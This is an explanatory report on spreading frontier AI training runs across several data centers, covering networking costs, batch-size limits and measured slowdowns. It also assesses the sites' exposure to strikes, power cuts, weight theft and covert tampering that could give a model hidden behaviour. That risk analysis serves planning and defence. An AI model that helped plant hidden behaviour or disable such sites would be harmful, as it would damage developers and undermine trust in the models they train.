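# Training frontier AI across many data centers: methods, costs and vulnerability to attack

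## Why has frontier training been kept in one place, and why does that create a target?

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of specialized chips and lasts weeks or months. Developers have mostly kept each run at one site, a single data center campus whose buildings are close enough to share a power supply and a local network. They do this because the chips must exchange large amounts of data, some of it hundreds of times a second, which is easier over short links. This also puts the whole run, and tens of billions of dollars of equipment, in one place that anyone can find in satellite photographs. A developer could instead spread a run over several distant campuses, but whether that is worth doing depends on how the training run works.

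### The training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that predict what comes next in a stretch of text. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training starts with weights that predict badly and repeatedly makes small corrections to them. Each round of correction is a training step, which *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic that training generates, divides into four phases.

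In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token in a portion of text. The backward pass then uses the prediction errors to calculate, for each weight, which way to change it to reduce those errors and how much difference the change would make. These values form the gradient, which has one entry per weight and is therefore about as large as the model itself. The chips add up gradients from many portions of text and update the weights only after covering a whole batch, typically one to ten million tokens.

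Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so it has to wait for that update. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At ten million tokens per batch, that takes about one and a half million consecutive steps.

### Why a step takes thousands of chips

A single chip doesn't have enough memory to train a frontier model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, and Avesani and colleagues estimate that training requires a total of four to ten times the model's size. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit of AI computing power, has 80 gigabytes of memory.

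Training a frontier model in a reasonable time takes far more chips than holding it in memory. For Llama 3.1 405B, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Towards Scale-Up Networking* that about 100 H100s can hold the weights, the gradients and the other numbers needed for the update. They estimated that finishing within 60 days takes about 18,500, assuming six arithmetic operations per weight per token and chips that sustain 40 percent of their peak speed. This is close to the more than 16,000 H100s that Meta reported using.

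### Four ways to divide the work

Developers split a training run among chips in several ways at once, and these methods differ enormously in how much data the chips must send and how often.

Data parallelism divides the batch. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and computes a gradient from its share of the text. The replicas then combine their gradients and all make the same update, which keeps them identical. Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers, the successive stages of calculation that text passes through. Different machines hold different layers, and each sends its results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a single layer among chips. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token goes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, and the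 tokens travel to them and back.

Avesani and colleagues calculated the traffic for a small model with 128 million weights on eight chips. That model has no experts, so the expert figure below comes from Xu and colleagues' calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger Chinese model that sends each token to eight of 256 experts.

| Kind of parallelism | What the chips exchange | Amount and frequency | Usual reach |
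|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | 50 MB every 1.5 to 3 milliseconds | One server, or an equally fast group of chips |
| Expert | Tokens going to experts and coming back | Up to 117 MB per chip at each expert layer | A high-speed cluster |
| Pipeline | Results at the boundary between two groups of layers | 50 MB forward and 50 MB back for each portion of text | Neighboring machines or zones |
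| Data | Gradients | 256 MB once per step | Different buildings |

By these figures, each chip in the small model exchanges roughly fifty times as much data per second under tensor parallelism as under data parallelism. Gradients do grow with the model, and for Llama 3.1 405B they come to some 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. But the exchange still happens only once per step, and a step on about 100,000 of Meta's chips lasts around 20 seconds, as Salpekar, Varma and colleagues report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). (GPUs are the type of chip that does most AI training.)

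### Bandwidth, latency and distance

Two properties of a link decide whether it can carry this traffic. Bandwidth is the number of bits it carries per second, and latency is the time a signal takes to cross it. Xu and colleagues give the usual approximation:

time for an exchange ≈ (number of rounds × latency) + (amount of data ÷ bandwidth)

A developer can buy more bandwidth by laying more fiber, but money does much less to reduce latency. Light in optical fiber takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometer, a figure used in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. A distance of a thousand kilometers adds five milliseconds each way. Chips using tensor parallelism, which requires an exchange every millisecond or two, would spend most of their time waiting. For data parallelism, five milliseconds hardly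 matters beside a 20-second step, and the difficulty is bandwidth.

Expert parallelism is demanding on both counts. Each chip needs at least 117 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to keep the DeepSeek-V3 exchange within a millisecond. The best current adapters for links between servers carry 100 gigabytes per second per port, and several chips may share one. *HybridEP* (2025), a proposal for running expert parallelism between data centers, notes that developers rarely run it outside high-performance clusters.

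Meta follows the same order in the training runs that *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes, which use about 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Tensor and expert parallelism stay inside a zone, which is a section of one building with its own fast network. Pipeline parallelism runs between zones, and only data parallelism runs between buildings. With this layout, 11.3 percent of the traffic leaves a building. Even at this scale, latency between buildings is 30 times that between two GPUs in the same rack, according to measurements by Salpekar and colleagues.

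Frontier training does not strictly require a single campus, because the physical case for keeping GPUs close together is very strong within a replica but much weaker between replicas. In Meta's main configuration for Llama 3.1 405B, one replica took up 128 GPUs, with eight for tensor parallelism in each of 16 pipeline stages. Xu and colleagues' 60-day run would need 145 such replicas, which would have to share only gradients with one another.

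### Why developers still preferred one campus

Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning that all replicas combine gradients after every step before any of them continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement, says frontier training has traditionally depended on near-perfect synchronization among identical chips. A synchronous run is only as fast as its slowest part, and in the usual setup one broken GPU stops all the others.

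Engineers measure this loss using goodput, the share of a cluster's allotted time that goes into useful training steps. Meta achieved 95 to 97 percent on about 32,000 GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found a failure every 18 minutes and a restart time of up to ten minutes, which leaves a goodput of 44 percent. They raised it to 80 percent by restarting only the faulty replica while the others kept training. A run that can continue after losing a replica could in principle continue after losing a building, although they designed the system to handle broken hardware, not attacks.

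Epoch AI notes that training across distant sites adds points of failure, complicates scheduling and saving progress, and requires separate permits in every jurisdiction. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because any technique that works across long distances also works within one campus, but not vice versa. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can power and to spread out when they run short of electricity. Li and colleagues report that Meta has reached that point, and that grid limits are pushing its next training runs into several regions.

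### How large the largest site is

At the end of November 2026, the largest AI data center was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates its IT power (the electricity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling) at 1,246 megawatts. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, built for Anthropic, follows with 1,037, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

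The ranking changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, listed New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2, which had 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put that site at 239 megawatts a year earlier. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

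Epoch AI expects about four in five of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates measure capacity rather than the size of a training run. The largest site, Colossus 2, may not host the largest run, because SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use it. No single site holds most of the world's AI computing. Colossus 2 accounts for about 8 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 data centers that Epoch AI covers, so a strike there would leave most of that capacity intact, though it could still end a particular run.

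### What an attacker could do

If a training run needs all its chips at once and they are all at one site, anyone who can disable that site can stop the run. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, call data centers attractive targets because they are large, fixed and expensive, and because they rely on local power, water and data lines that an enemy can also hit. They add that being inside the United States or China gives a data center some protection against all but the most aggressive attacks. Iran has already struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage will deter a reckless AI project.

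"Attack" covers four harms, and they do not all depend on there being one site.

Keeping training at one site makes it a target for physical destruction. If the site were destroyed, a developer with copies of the weights saved elsewhere would keep at least some of what the model had learned, but would lose the machines and the time needed to replace them. Epoch AI put the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion when the site had 946 megawatts. If the same chips were split equally among ten sites, a strike on one site would destroy a tenth of them, and the training run would survive if the software could carry on without them.

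Losing power or network access can stop a training run without damaging the chips. The vulnerable equipment may be outside the site. For example, xAI put gas turbines for its Colossus 2 data center across the state line in Mississippi. Splitting training across sites on separate grids would spread this risk, but gradients would then travel over long cables between sites instead of staying on one campus.

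Covert tampering means altering the training data, code or gradients to make the model worse or give it a hidden behavior. It requires access, so the number of sites matters only to the extent that it changes who has access. Because replicas combine their gradients, a corrupted contribution from one enters the update that all of them make. Even accidental corruption is hard to trace, and a saboteur would presumably choose something less conspicuous. In the 32,000-GPU run, Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one fault, 32 out of two trillion weights had jumped to enormous values.

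A thief needs to copy the weights only once, from any site. A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping training in one place may make theft easier to prevent, because when replicas train at several sites, each site normally holds the complete model and needs the same protection.

### Three degrees of dispersal

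The mildest form of dispersal is to train across nearby buildings in one region. Meta did this when it went from 16,000 GPUs in one building for Llama 3 to more than 100,000 across multiple buildings for Llama 4. Such buildings may be a few kilometers apart or tens of kilometers apart. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about ten kilometers apart as one data center. An attacker may also be able to treat them as one target, and a regional blackout may shut them all down.

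A single developer can also spread a training run more widely, across sites hundreds or thousands of kilometers apart that are linked by dedicated fiber. Epoch AI has sketched a ten-gigawatt run of this kind. Latency between the sites rises to milliseconds, and the sites can draw on different power grids.

In the most distributed form of training, many owners pool their machines over the public internet, and bandwidth becomes the main obstacle. Epoch AI calculates that a business connection of 10 gigabits per second, with a latency of 100 milliseconds, can send the gradients of a model with 560 million weights in about a second. Llama 3.1 405B has about 700 times as many weights, so its gradients would take much longer to send over the same connection.

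The terminology is unsettled. "Distributed training" once meant any run on more than one GPU, which now describes every frontier run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes keeping "distributed" for runs across distant pools of computing under one coordinating body, and "decentralized" for runs on community-provided machines without such a body. The difference matters for policy because a government can regulate a single company in ways it cannot regulate a loose network of volunteers. Epoch AI, however, calls its one-developer design "decentralized". Kryś and colleagues also concede that no training network had yet eliminated central coordination entirely.

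The terms below therefore distinguish runs by who owns the machines and how they are connected. *Multi-site training* is one developer's run, spread over distant sites under central coordination. A *decentralized run* pools the machines of many owners over the public internet, whether or not somebody coordinates it. The questions for both are how much dispersal adds to training time and expense, how much it reduces model quality, and which of the four harms it protects against.

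## How can one synchronized run span several data centers?

A synchronized run can span several data centers by using data parallelism between them, with each site training at least one complete replica of the model and exchanging only gradients with the others.

### Dividing and recombining a batch

At each step, the developer divides the batch among the sites in proportion to their computing power, so a site with twice as many chips receives twice as much text and all sites finish at about the same time. Each site merges the gradients from its replicas into one, and the sites then combine these into a gradient for the whole batch.

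For M sites, the combined gradient is

g = (b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + b_M g_M) ÷ B

where g₁ is the average gradient at the first site, b₁ is the number of tokens that site processed, and B is the number of tokens in the whole batch. A single campus would compute the same value from the same batch, apart from small rounding differences. Dispersal therefore changes nothing in the mathematics of training. It only adds the time that the sites spend waiting for one another's gradients.

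If every site sent its gradient to a central one, the links to that site would become a bottleneck. Developers avoid this with an all-reduce, which gives every participant the sum of everyone's numbers. In a ring all-reduce, each participant sends data only to the next one in the ring. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) gives an example with four workers, each of which splits its gradient into four equal parts, a, b, c and d. In the first round, worker 1 sends its part a to worker 2, worker 2 sends its part b to worker 3, and so on around the ring. Each worker adds the part it receives to its own copy and passes the sum on in the next round. After three rounds, each worker holds the complete sum for one part. In three more rounds, the workers pass these sums around the ring until each has all four.

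With p participants, this takes 2(p − 1) rounds, and each participant sends 2(p − 1)/p times the size of the gradient, which is less than twice its size however many sites join. Patarasuk and Yuan proved in 2009 that a ring makes the best possible use of bandwidth, as the survey *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020) recounts. The number of rounds grows with the number of participants, and *Communication-Efficient Distributed Deep Learning* (2020), another survey, identifies this as the method's weakness in large clusters. This growth matters less between data centers, because each round only has to cover the distance to the next site.

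### The time for one synchronization

For a ring of sites, the general formula for the time of an exchange becomes

synchronization time = propagation delay + (bits sent ÷ bandwidth)

The length of the fiber determines the propagation delay, and the number of weights determines the bits sent. If the chips stand idle during the whole exchange, the run slows down by

slowdown = synchronization time ÷ computing time per step

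This is the worst case, because chips can start sending some gradients while they are still computing others.

Suppose two sites 1,000 kilometers apart train Llama 3.1 405B over a link that carries ten terabits per second in each direction. Sending the gradients, about 6.5 terabits, takes 0.65 seconds, and propagation adds roughly 0.01 seconds. Exchanging gradients this way lengthens the run by about 3 percent if each step takes 20 seconds of computing, and by 33 percent if each step takes two seconds.

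### Critical batch size

A developer can make steps longer by enlarging the batch. The chips then compute for longer between exchanges, and the run needs fewer exchanges. For a run of fixed duration on D tokens,

computing time per step = duration × B ÷ D

The critical batch size limits how far this can go. A gradient computed from a small amount of text is a noisy estimate of the best direction for the weights. More text makes the estimate more accurate, but beyond a certain point it adds little. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with the formula

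D = D_min × (1 + B ÷ B_crit)

Here D is the number of training tokens a model needs to reach a given accuracy, D_min is the number it would need with small batches, and B_crit is the critical batch size. A run at the critical batch size needs twice D_min tokens, and so twice the computation. Still larger batches need even more tokens but hardly reduce the number of steps.

Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 models and found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of training data, not the size of the model. It grows slightly more slowly than the square root of the number of tokens, with an exponent of 0.462. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang and colleagues had found nearly the same exponent, 0.47, with a different training setup.

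If a run's training data grow a hundredfold, the critical batch grows only about eightfold, so the run needs about twelve times as many steps. To finish in the same number of days, it must complete each step in about a twelfth of the time, so any network delay takes up a larger share of the step.

### A ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out what a synchronized run would require at ten gigawatts. About 7.4 gigawatts of that would reach the computing hardware, six times the IT power of Colossus 2. The design places data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 307 to 779 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects the sites in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The data centers would hold about 51,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or 3.7 million GPUs.

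The model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion weights, of which four trillion are used for each token. It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days, using about 100 times as much computation as Grok 4, the largest run at that time. Epoch AI chose a run devoted entirely to predicting text because it is the hardest case to spread out. It expects that a real project would spend much of this computing power on generating synthetic data and on reinforcement learning, which are easier to spread out.

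The formula from Bergsma and colleagues, extrapolated to 2,000 trillion tokens, gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run has about 1.8 million steps, and each can take 4.8 seconds. The largest site, in Maryland, would process about 85 million tokens per step, and the smallest, in Illinois, about 34 million.

Epoch AI uses a version of the ring all-reduce that sends data in both directions at once, so one trip around the ring is enough. Propagation takes 24 milliseconds, and the switches add 28 microseconds at each site, less than a millisecond in total.

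Most of the delay comes from the volume of data. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (1,150 terabits), and each link has to carry almost that much in each direction. Links of six petabits per second would do this in about 190 milliseconds. Synchronization would take about 220 milliseconds in all, or 4.5 percent of the computing time. Epoch AI rounds this up to a delay of at most five days on a 100-day run.

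Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. That rate requires about 120 pairs of fibers, each carrying 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second. The racks could handle it, since even those at the smallest site have a combined external bandwidth of 44 petabits per second.

### What the network costs

| Item | Cost in Epoch AI's design |
|---|---|
| Fiber and installation, about $60,000 per kilometer | $290 million |
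| Switches, about 240 per site | $120 million |
| **Network in total** | **$410 million** |
| Data center buildings | About $90 billion |
| GB200 racks, $3 million each | About $150 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that the buildings would cost about $90 billion. Builders charge an average of $11.7 million per megawatt of IT power, but the ten gigawatts also include cooling and other overhead, so Epoch AI converts to IT power before applying that price. Applying it to the full ten gigawatts would overstate the cost, at almost $120 billion. The network adds less than half a percent to the cost of the buildings, and less than 0.2 percent to the cost of buildings and racks together.

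The network estimate is probably too low, but not by enough to change the conclusion. It excludes the amplifiers along the route, which Epoch AI expects to cost less than $5 million, and the transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back. Each link needs 7,500 channels with a transceiver at both ends, so the ring needs 345,000 transceivers. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, which is more than eight times the listed cost of the network but only about 1.4 percent of the cost of buildings and racks.

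Permits could be a bigger obstacle than money, and Epoch AI's estimate doesn't include permit delays. If one missing permit delayed the ring by a month, the project would lose over six times as many days as it would to synchronization.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The table below changes one or two features of the design at a time. It keeps the 100 days of computing and assumes that chips never compute while they exchange gradients.

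| Case | Computing per step | Synchronization | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 4.5% |
| Batch of 305 million tokens | 1.3 s | 0.22 s | 16% |
| Batch ten times smaller (110 million) | 0.48 s | 0.22 s | 45% |
| Bandwidth ten times lower (0.6 petabits per second) | 4.8 s | 1.9 s | 41% |
| Batch and bandwidth both ten times lower | 0.48 s | 1.9 s | About 410% |
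| 31 weights in total for each active one, instead of 18 | 4.8 s | 0.35 s | 7% |
| 20 training tokens per active weight, instead of 500 | 11.6 s | 0.98 s | 8.5% |

The batch size is the least certain of these inputs. The largest run by Bergsma and colleagues used 0.55 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI extends their curve more than 3,600-fold. Reports on recent models give batch sizes for runs partway across this gap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a maximum batch of 94.4 million tokens for a run on 33 trillion tokens in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and a constant batch of 100.6 million for a run on 45 trillion in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Arcee AI's batch reached 134 million tokens in a run on 17 trillion, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). For comparison, *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) lists GPT-3's final batch as 3.2 million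 tokens.

For the three recent runs, the formula gives critical batch sizes of about 170, 196 and 125 million tokens. The developers used batches ranging from half the predicted limit to slightly above it, which suggests that the formula does not greatly overestimate the limit for runs on tens of trillions of tokens. But a batch of 1.1 billion tokens is eight times the largest they used, for a run on 44 times as much data as the longest of the three.

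Experiments give mixed support for increasing the batch size further. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared optimizers, the rules that turn a gradient into a change in the weights. At batches of up to 100 million tokens, training stayed stable and accurate with two newer optimizers, Muon and SOAP, but got worse with AdamW, the usual choice and the one behind the critical-batch formula. Mixture-of-experts models have a further advantage because each expert receives only a small part of the batch. If every token goes to eight of 256 experts, an average expert sees 3 percent of the tokens, so the large batch mainly strains the parts of the model that all tokens share. Even with Muon, larger batches tended to fall behind smaller ones as runs grew longer.

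*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) instead estimates which batch size gives the most accurate model for a fixed number of tokens, D. Its fit, also based on AdamW, is 0.67 × D^0.57, again regardless of model size. For 2,000 trillion tokens, this extrapolates to about 305 million, little more than a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. Batches within about a factor of two of the optimum waste at most 5 percent of the computation. A batch of 600 million would therefore be a reasonable compromise, and synchronization would then add about 8 percent.

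Epoch AI's comparison also leaves out the extra tokens that a large batch requires. By the formula from Bergsma and colleagues, a run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of tokens, while a run with 305 million tokens per batch needs only 1.28 times the minimum. To reach the same accuracy as the original design, the smaller-batch run would take about 74 days (64 of computing and 10 of synchronization) instead of 105. A developer would finish sooner with the smaller batch, whether on one campus or across several sites. But spreading the smaller-batch run across sites would make it take up to 16 percent longer than on one campus, compared with 5 percent for the original design.

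With a batch of 110 million tokens, faster links could not bring the delay back below 5 percent. Five percent of a 0.48-second step is 24 milliseconds, and signal propagation alone takes that long. Even limiting the delay to 10 percent would require about 49 petabits per second on each link, more than the combined external bandwidth of all the racks at the smallest site. The developer would instead have to shorten the ring or run the exchange at the same time as computation.

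Data centers can hide part of the time spent exchanging gradients by overlapping the exchange with computation. The backward pass starts at the last layer and works toward the first, so the gradients of the later layers are ready early. Li and colleagues report that Meta sends each layer's gradients while the chips are still computing those of earlier layers. But chips process their share of a batch in many small portions, called microbatches, and a layer's gradient is complete only when the last microbatch has passed through it. This limits the overlap to the end of the step, unless the sites send partial sums, which increases traffic.

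Bandwidth is easier to control, since a developer spending $240 billion on buildings and racks can afford more fiber. Reliability over long distances is less certain. Epoch AI allows for about one lost packet of data per synchronization, which would delay it by a millisecond, but Li and colleagues find that Meta's rate of packet loss is more than 20 times as high between regions as inside a building.

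The ratio of total to active weights affects the delay because sites exchange gradients for all the weights, while computing time depends only on the active ones. Arcee's Trinity Large has 400 billion weights and activates 13 billion per token, a ratio of 31 to 1. With that ratio, Epoch AI's model would have about 123 trillion weights, and the delay would be 7 percent. The amount of training data per weight also affects the delay. Epoch AI assumes 500 tokens per active weight, which yields a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The usual rule for getting the most accuracy from a given amount of computation is 20 tokens per active weight. A model that followed it would have 20 trillion active weights and 360 trillion in total. Its steps would be longer, but its gradients would be five times as large, and the delay would be 8.5 percent.

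### Running the pipeline between sites

Sites can also use pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds different layers of the model. For example, one site can hold the first half of the layers and another the second half. For each microbatch, the first site sends only the output of its last layer, and the second site returns the gradient of that output during the backward pass. The weight gradients, which sites exchange in data parallelism, stay at the site that holds the layers.

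Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025), in *CrossPipe*, argue that this is generally the better choice when bandwidth is scarce. They compare two quantities. Data parallelism sends one number per weight. When all replicas pass a microbatch across the boundary, the pipeline sends

sequence length × model width × number of replicas

where the width is how many numbers represent each token between layers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the gradient is about 24 times as large as one such transfer. For DeepSeek-V3, it is 182 times as large. Mixture-of-experts models favor the pipeline because adding experts increases the number of weights, and with it the gradient, but does not increase what crosses the boundary.

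These ratios overstate the saving, since the sites exchange gradients once per step but send pipeline results for every microbatch. Over a whole step, results for every token in the batch cross the boundary between sites. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168 and trained with batches of up to 63 million tokens, so the pipeline would send about 450 billion numbers in each direction, compared with 685 billion for the gradient. The gradient is only 1.5 times as large, and a large enough batch would erase the difference. The pipeline does spread its traffic over the step, whereas most gradients are ready only at the end.

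Chips spend more time waiting, because the second site cannot start on a microbatch until the first site's results arrive. With ordinary schedules, these delays accumulate over the step. CrossPipe reorders the work so that chips can do other work while they wait. In tests on one cluster with artificial delays between its halves, this reduced training time by up to 33.6 percent compared with standard schedules.

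Chen and colleagues also simulated training Llama 3.1 405B across two linked sites. At 4 gigabytes per second, the pipeline was up to three times as fast as data parallelism. Above 1,024 gigabytes per second, the difference was negligible. At 64 gigabytes per second, the pipeline run took 1.3 times as long as an ideal run at one site. Latencies between 4 and 128 milliseconds made little difference, because each pipeline stage took about 109 milliseconds to compute its part of the forward pass.

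The analysis assumes at most four sites. If 23 sites each held a slice of the model, every microbatch would cross 22 boundaries between sites in each direction. A developer with that many sites would more likely divide them into a few groups, run a pipeline within each group and use data parallelism between groups.

The choice also depends on the model. In Meta's tests with limited bandwidth between clusters, Li and colleagues found data parallelism faster for a model without experts trained with many microbatches, and the pipeline faster for a model with 128 experts. In Epoch AI's design, the pipeline could save at most the 4.5 percent that gradient exchange adds. With a tenth of the bandwidth, gradient exchange would add 41 percent, and a developer would have much more reason to consider the pipeline.

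## What slowdown has been measured, and who already trains across sites?

Epoch AI calculated its 4.5 percent slowdown for a network that nobody has built. Nvidia lost about 4 percent of its training speed when it split a run over a real link between two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, but the test used only about 3,000 GPUs. Google and Meta have trained frontier models across several data centers, and OpenAI has trained one across several clusters. Those runs were much larger, but the sites were either close together or an undisclosed distance apart.

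### Nvidia's test between Chicago and Virginia

In early 2025, Nvidia reported that training Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion weights, across two sites kept more than 96 percent of the speed of training it at one. The single-site run used 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Chicago, and the two-site run divided the same number equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. Utilization, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into training, was 51 percent at one site and 49 percent across two.

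A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel to the other site and back. Light would make the round trip through a straight 1,000-kilometer fiber in about 10 milliseconds, but real cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Estimates based on straight-line distance can therefore be half the actual latency.

Each site merged its own gradients before exchanging them with the other site. Nvidia spread this work over all the GPUs. Each GPU held its site's total gradient for one slice of the model, exchanged only that slice over the long link, and then shared the combined result with the rest of its site.

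To hide much of the remaining delay, Nvidia split the long-distance exchange into chunks. While one chunk travels between the cities, the GPUs keep computing or exchanging data within their own site. Each site also stores a full copy of the running statistics the optimizer uses to update the weights, so these never have to cross the link.

The slowdown in such a test depends on how long each step takes and how much data the link can carry. Nvidia gives neither figure, so it is hard to predict the slowdown for a larger run. With 100,000 GPUs and the same batch, each step would be about 33 times shorter, and the sites would have to exchange the same gradient about 33 times faster. A larger batch would lengthen the steps again, but the batch can usefully grow only up to the critical batch size.

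Nvidia measured speed but doesn't report training a model to completion over the link or comparing accuracy. Accuracy should not suffer, since two synchronized sites compute the same update as one. A bigger gap is that the test used only two sites and Nvidia doesn't describe the effect of a site or cable failure. A frontier run would have to cope with such failures for months.

### Meta's runs across buildings

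Meta has trained at frontier scale, but over much shorter distances. Starting with Llama 4, it has run training on more than 100,000 GPUs spread across several buildings. Li and colleagues don't give the exact distances between the buildings, but they put the latency at the low end of a range that starts at 50 microseconds, or about ten kilometers of fiber.

The links between buildings have a third to an eighth (1:3 to 1:8) of the bandwidth the GPUs could use at full speed. This bandwidth was enough for Meta because nearly nine-tenths of the traffic stays inside a building. Fewer than one in 10,000 packets between buildings ran into congestion, and 99 percent arrived within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building. Li and colleagues describe GPU utilization as high but don't compare these runs with one in a single building, so the slowdown from spreading them out remains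 unknown.

They built a test network of H100 clusters to measure the effect of longer or lower-bandwidth links. They could switch off links between the clusters and insert spools of up to 500 kilometers of fiber. At the lowest-bandwidth setting, 1:16, four of the 48 links remained.

They used the long spools to time data transfers, not to measure training speed. Transfer times generally rose linearly with distance. The exception was the largest all-reduce, which combined two gigabytes of data among 16 GPUs and needed manual tuning beyond 100 kilometers. To study training, they tested low-bandwidth links on small clusters and simulated the effects of latency and lost packets at the scale of Meta's real runs.

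| What they ran | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model without experts, 17 billion weights, 64 GPUs | Bandwidth cut to 1:16 | Data parallelism between buildings gave a 28% speedup over a pipeline |
| Mixture-of-experts model, 128 experts, 128 GPUs | Bandwidth cut to 1:16 | A pipeline between buildings gave a 49% speedup over data parallelism |
| Simulation of a run on 100,000 GPUs | Latency raised from 0.05 to 1 millisecond, no packets lost | Steps 7% longer with data parallelism, 10% with a pipeline |
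| The same simulation | Same increase in latency, 0.02% of packets lost | Steps 30% longer with data parallelism, 93% with a pipeline |

The first result depends on the batch size. When Li and colleagues halved the batch, which also halves the pipeline's traffic, the pipeline became as fast as data parallelism. With still smaller batches, it was faster.

The simulations give the best indication of how much distance would slow Meta's training. A latency of one millisecond corresponds to about 200 kilometers of fiber. Distance alone makes each step 7 percent longer, but if the link also loses one packet in 5,000, each step becomes 30 percent longer. The sender can learn of a loss only after a signal has traveled to the receiver and back. The usual protocol then resends the missing packet and everything sent after it, so each loss causes a longer delay on a longer link.

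Li and colleagues cite packet loss rates of 0.1 to 10 percent for networks between distant sites, at least five times the rate in the simulation. Dedicated fiber should perform better, but a developer would need to check this before starting a long training run. For links longer than about 20 kilometers, they suggest sending some redundant data with the original so that the receiver can reconstruct lost packets without waiting for them to be resent.

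Nvidia's smaller slowdown over a much longer distance is consistent with these results, because Nvidia used about 3 percent as many GPUs and arranged the run so that little besides gradients had to cross the link. Meta saves memory by dividing the stored weights among all GPUs in a group, including those in other buildings, so weights as well as gradients have to travel between buildings. Li and colleagues also tested an arrangement closer to Nvidia's, in which only gradients travel between buildings. It shortened steps by about 7 percent at 1:16. On wider links it was slightly slower, because it used more memory and so required smaller microbatches.

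Network hardware designed for short distances can also slow down longer links. When one type of Nvidia network card spreads a connection's packets over many paths, it can track at most 512 packets in transit, or about two megabytes of data. With a latency of one millisecond, this limits each connection to 16 gigabits per second. In the simulations, spreading packets over many paths worked best between nearby buildings, but at one millisecond it was up to 11 percent slower than sending each connection's packets along a single path. Opening more connections eases the limit, as long as the cards and switches can handle them.

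### How much better planning helps

Li and colleagues also wrote a program, ScaleAcross Explorer, that searches for the fastest way to divide and schedule a run. It sets, for example, the kind of parallelism to use between buildings, the microbatch size and the number of layers to process at a time.

For a mixture-of-experts model spread over two clusters ten kilometers apart, the program's plan was up to 2.19 times as fast as the one Meta's engineers had tuned by hand. For the model without experts, it was up to 2.83 times as fast. These gains were measured on links with very low bandwidth, which the engineers' settings suited poorly.

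In simulations of the 100,000-GPU run, the program shortened each step by only 1 to 8 percent, with the smallest improvement at a latency of one millisecond. Meta's engineers had already chosen the best option for that run, data parallelism between buildings. Better planning can therefore fix a badly arranged run, but it recovers little of the time that a well-arranged run loses to distance.

The program is limited to methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged. Sites could reduce their traffic much further by training independently for many steps before combining their results. Meta ruled this out for now because it could affect the model's accuracy and make tuning and debugging harder for researchers. If such a run learned poorly, they would have to determine whether the fault lay in the model, the data or the way the sites combined their work. Li and colleagues plan to consider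 these methods once the methods are ready for production.

### Google's Gemini runs

In its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Google says it trained Gemini Ultra, a frontier model, across multiple data centers on a large fleet of its own AI chips, called TPUs. Each group of 4,096 chips formed a SuperPod. Google divided the model among the chips inside each SuperPod and used data parallelism between SuperPods, synchronizing all of them at every step.

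Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the run used several sites and several clusters within each, but he would not say how many. He said training is usually distributed for resilience, for instance in case one site has power problems. Using several sites also let Google use more machines than one site had space and power for. Google therefore already saw dispersal partly as protection, although Kurian was talking about outages, not attacks.

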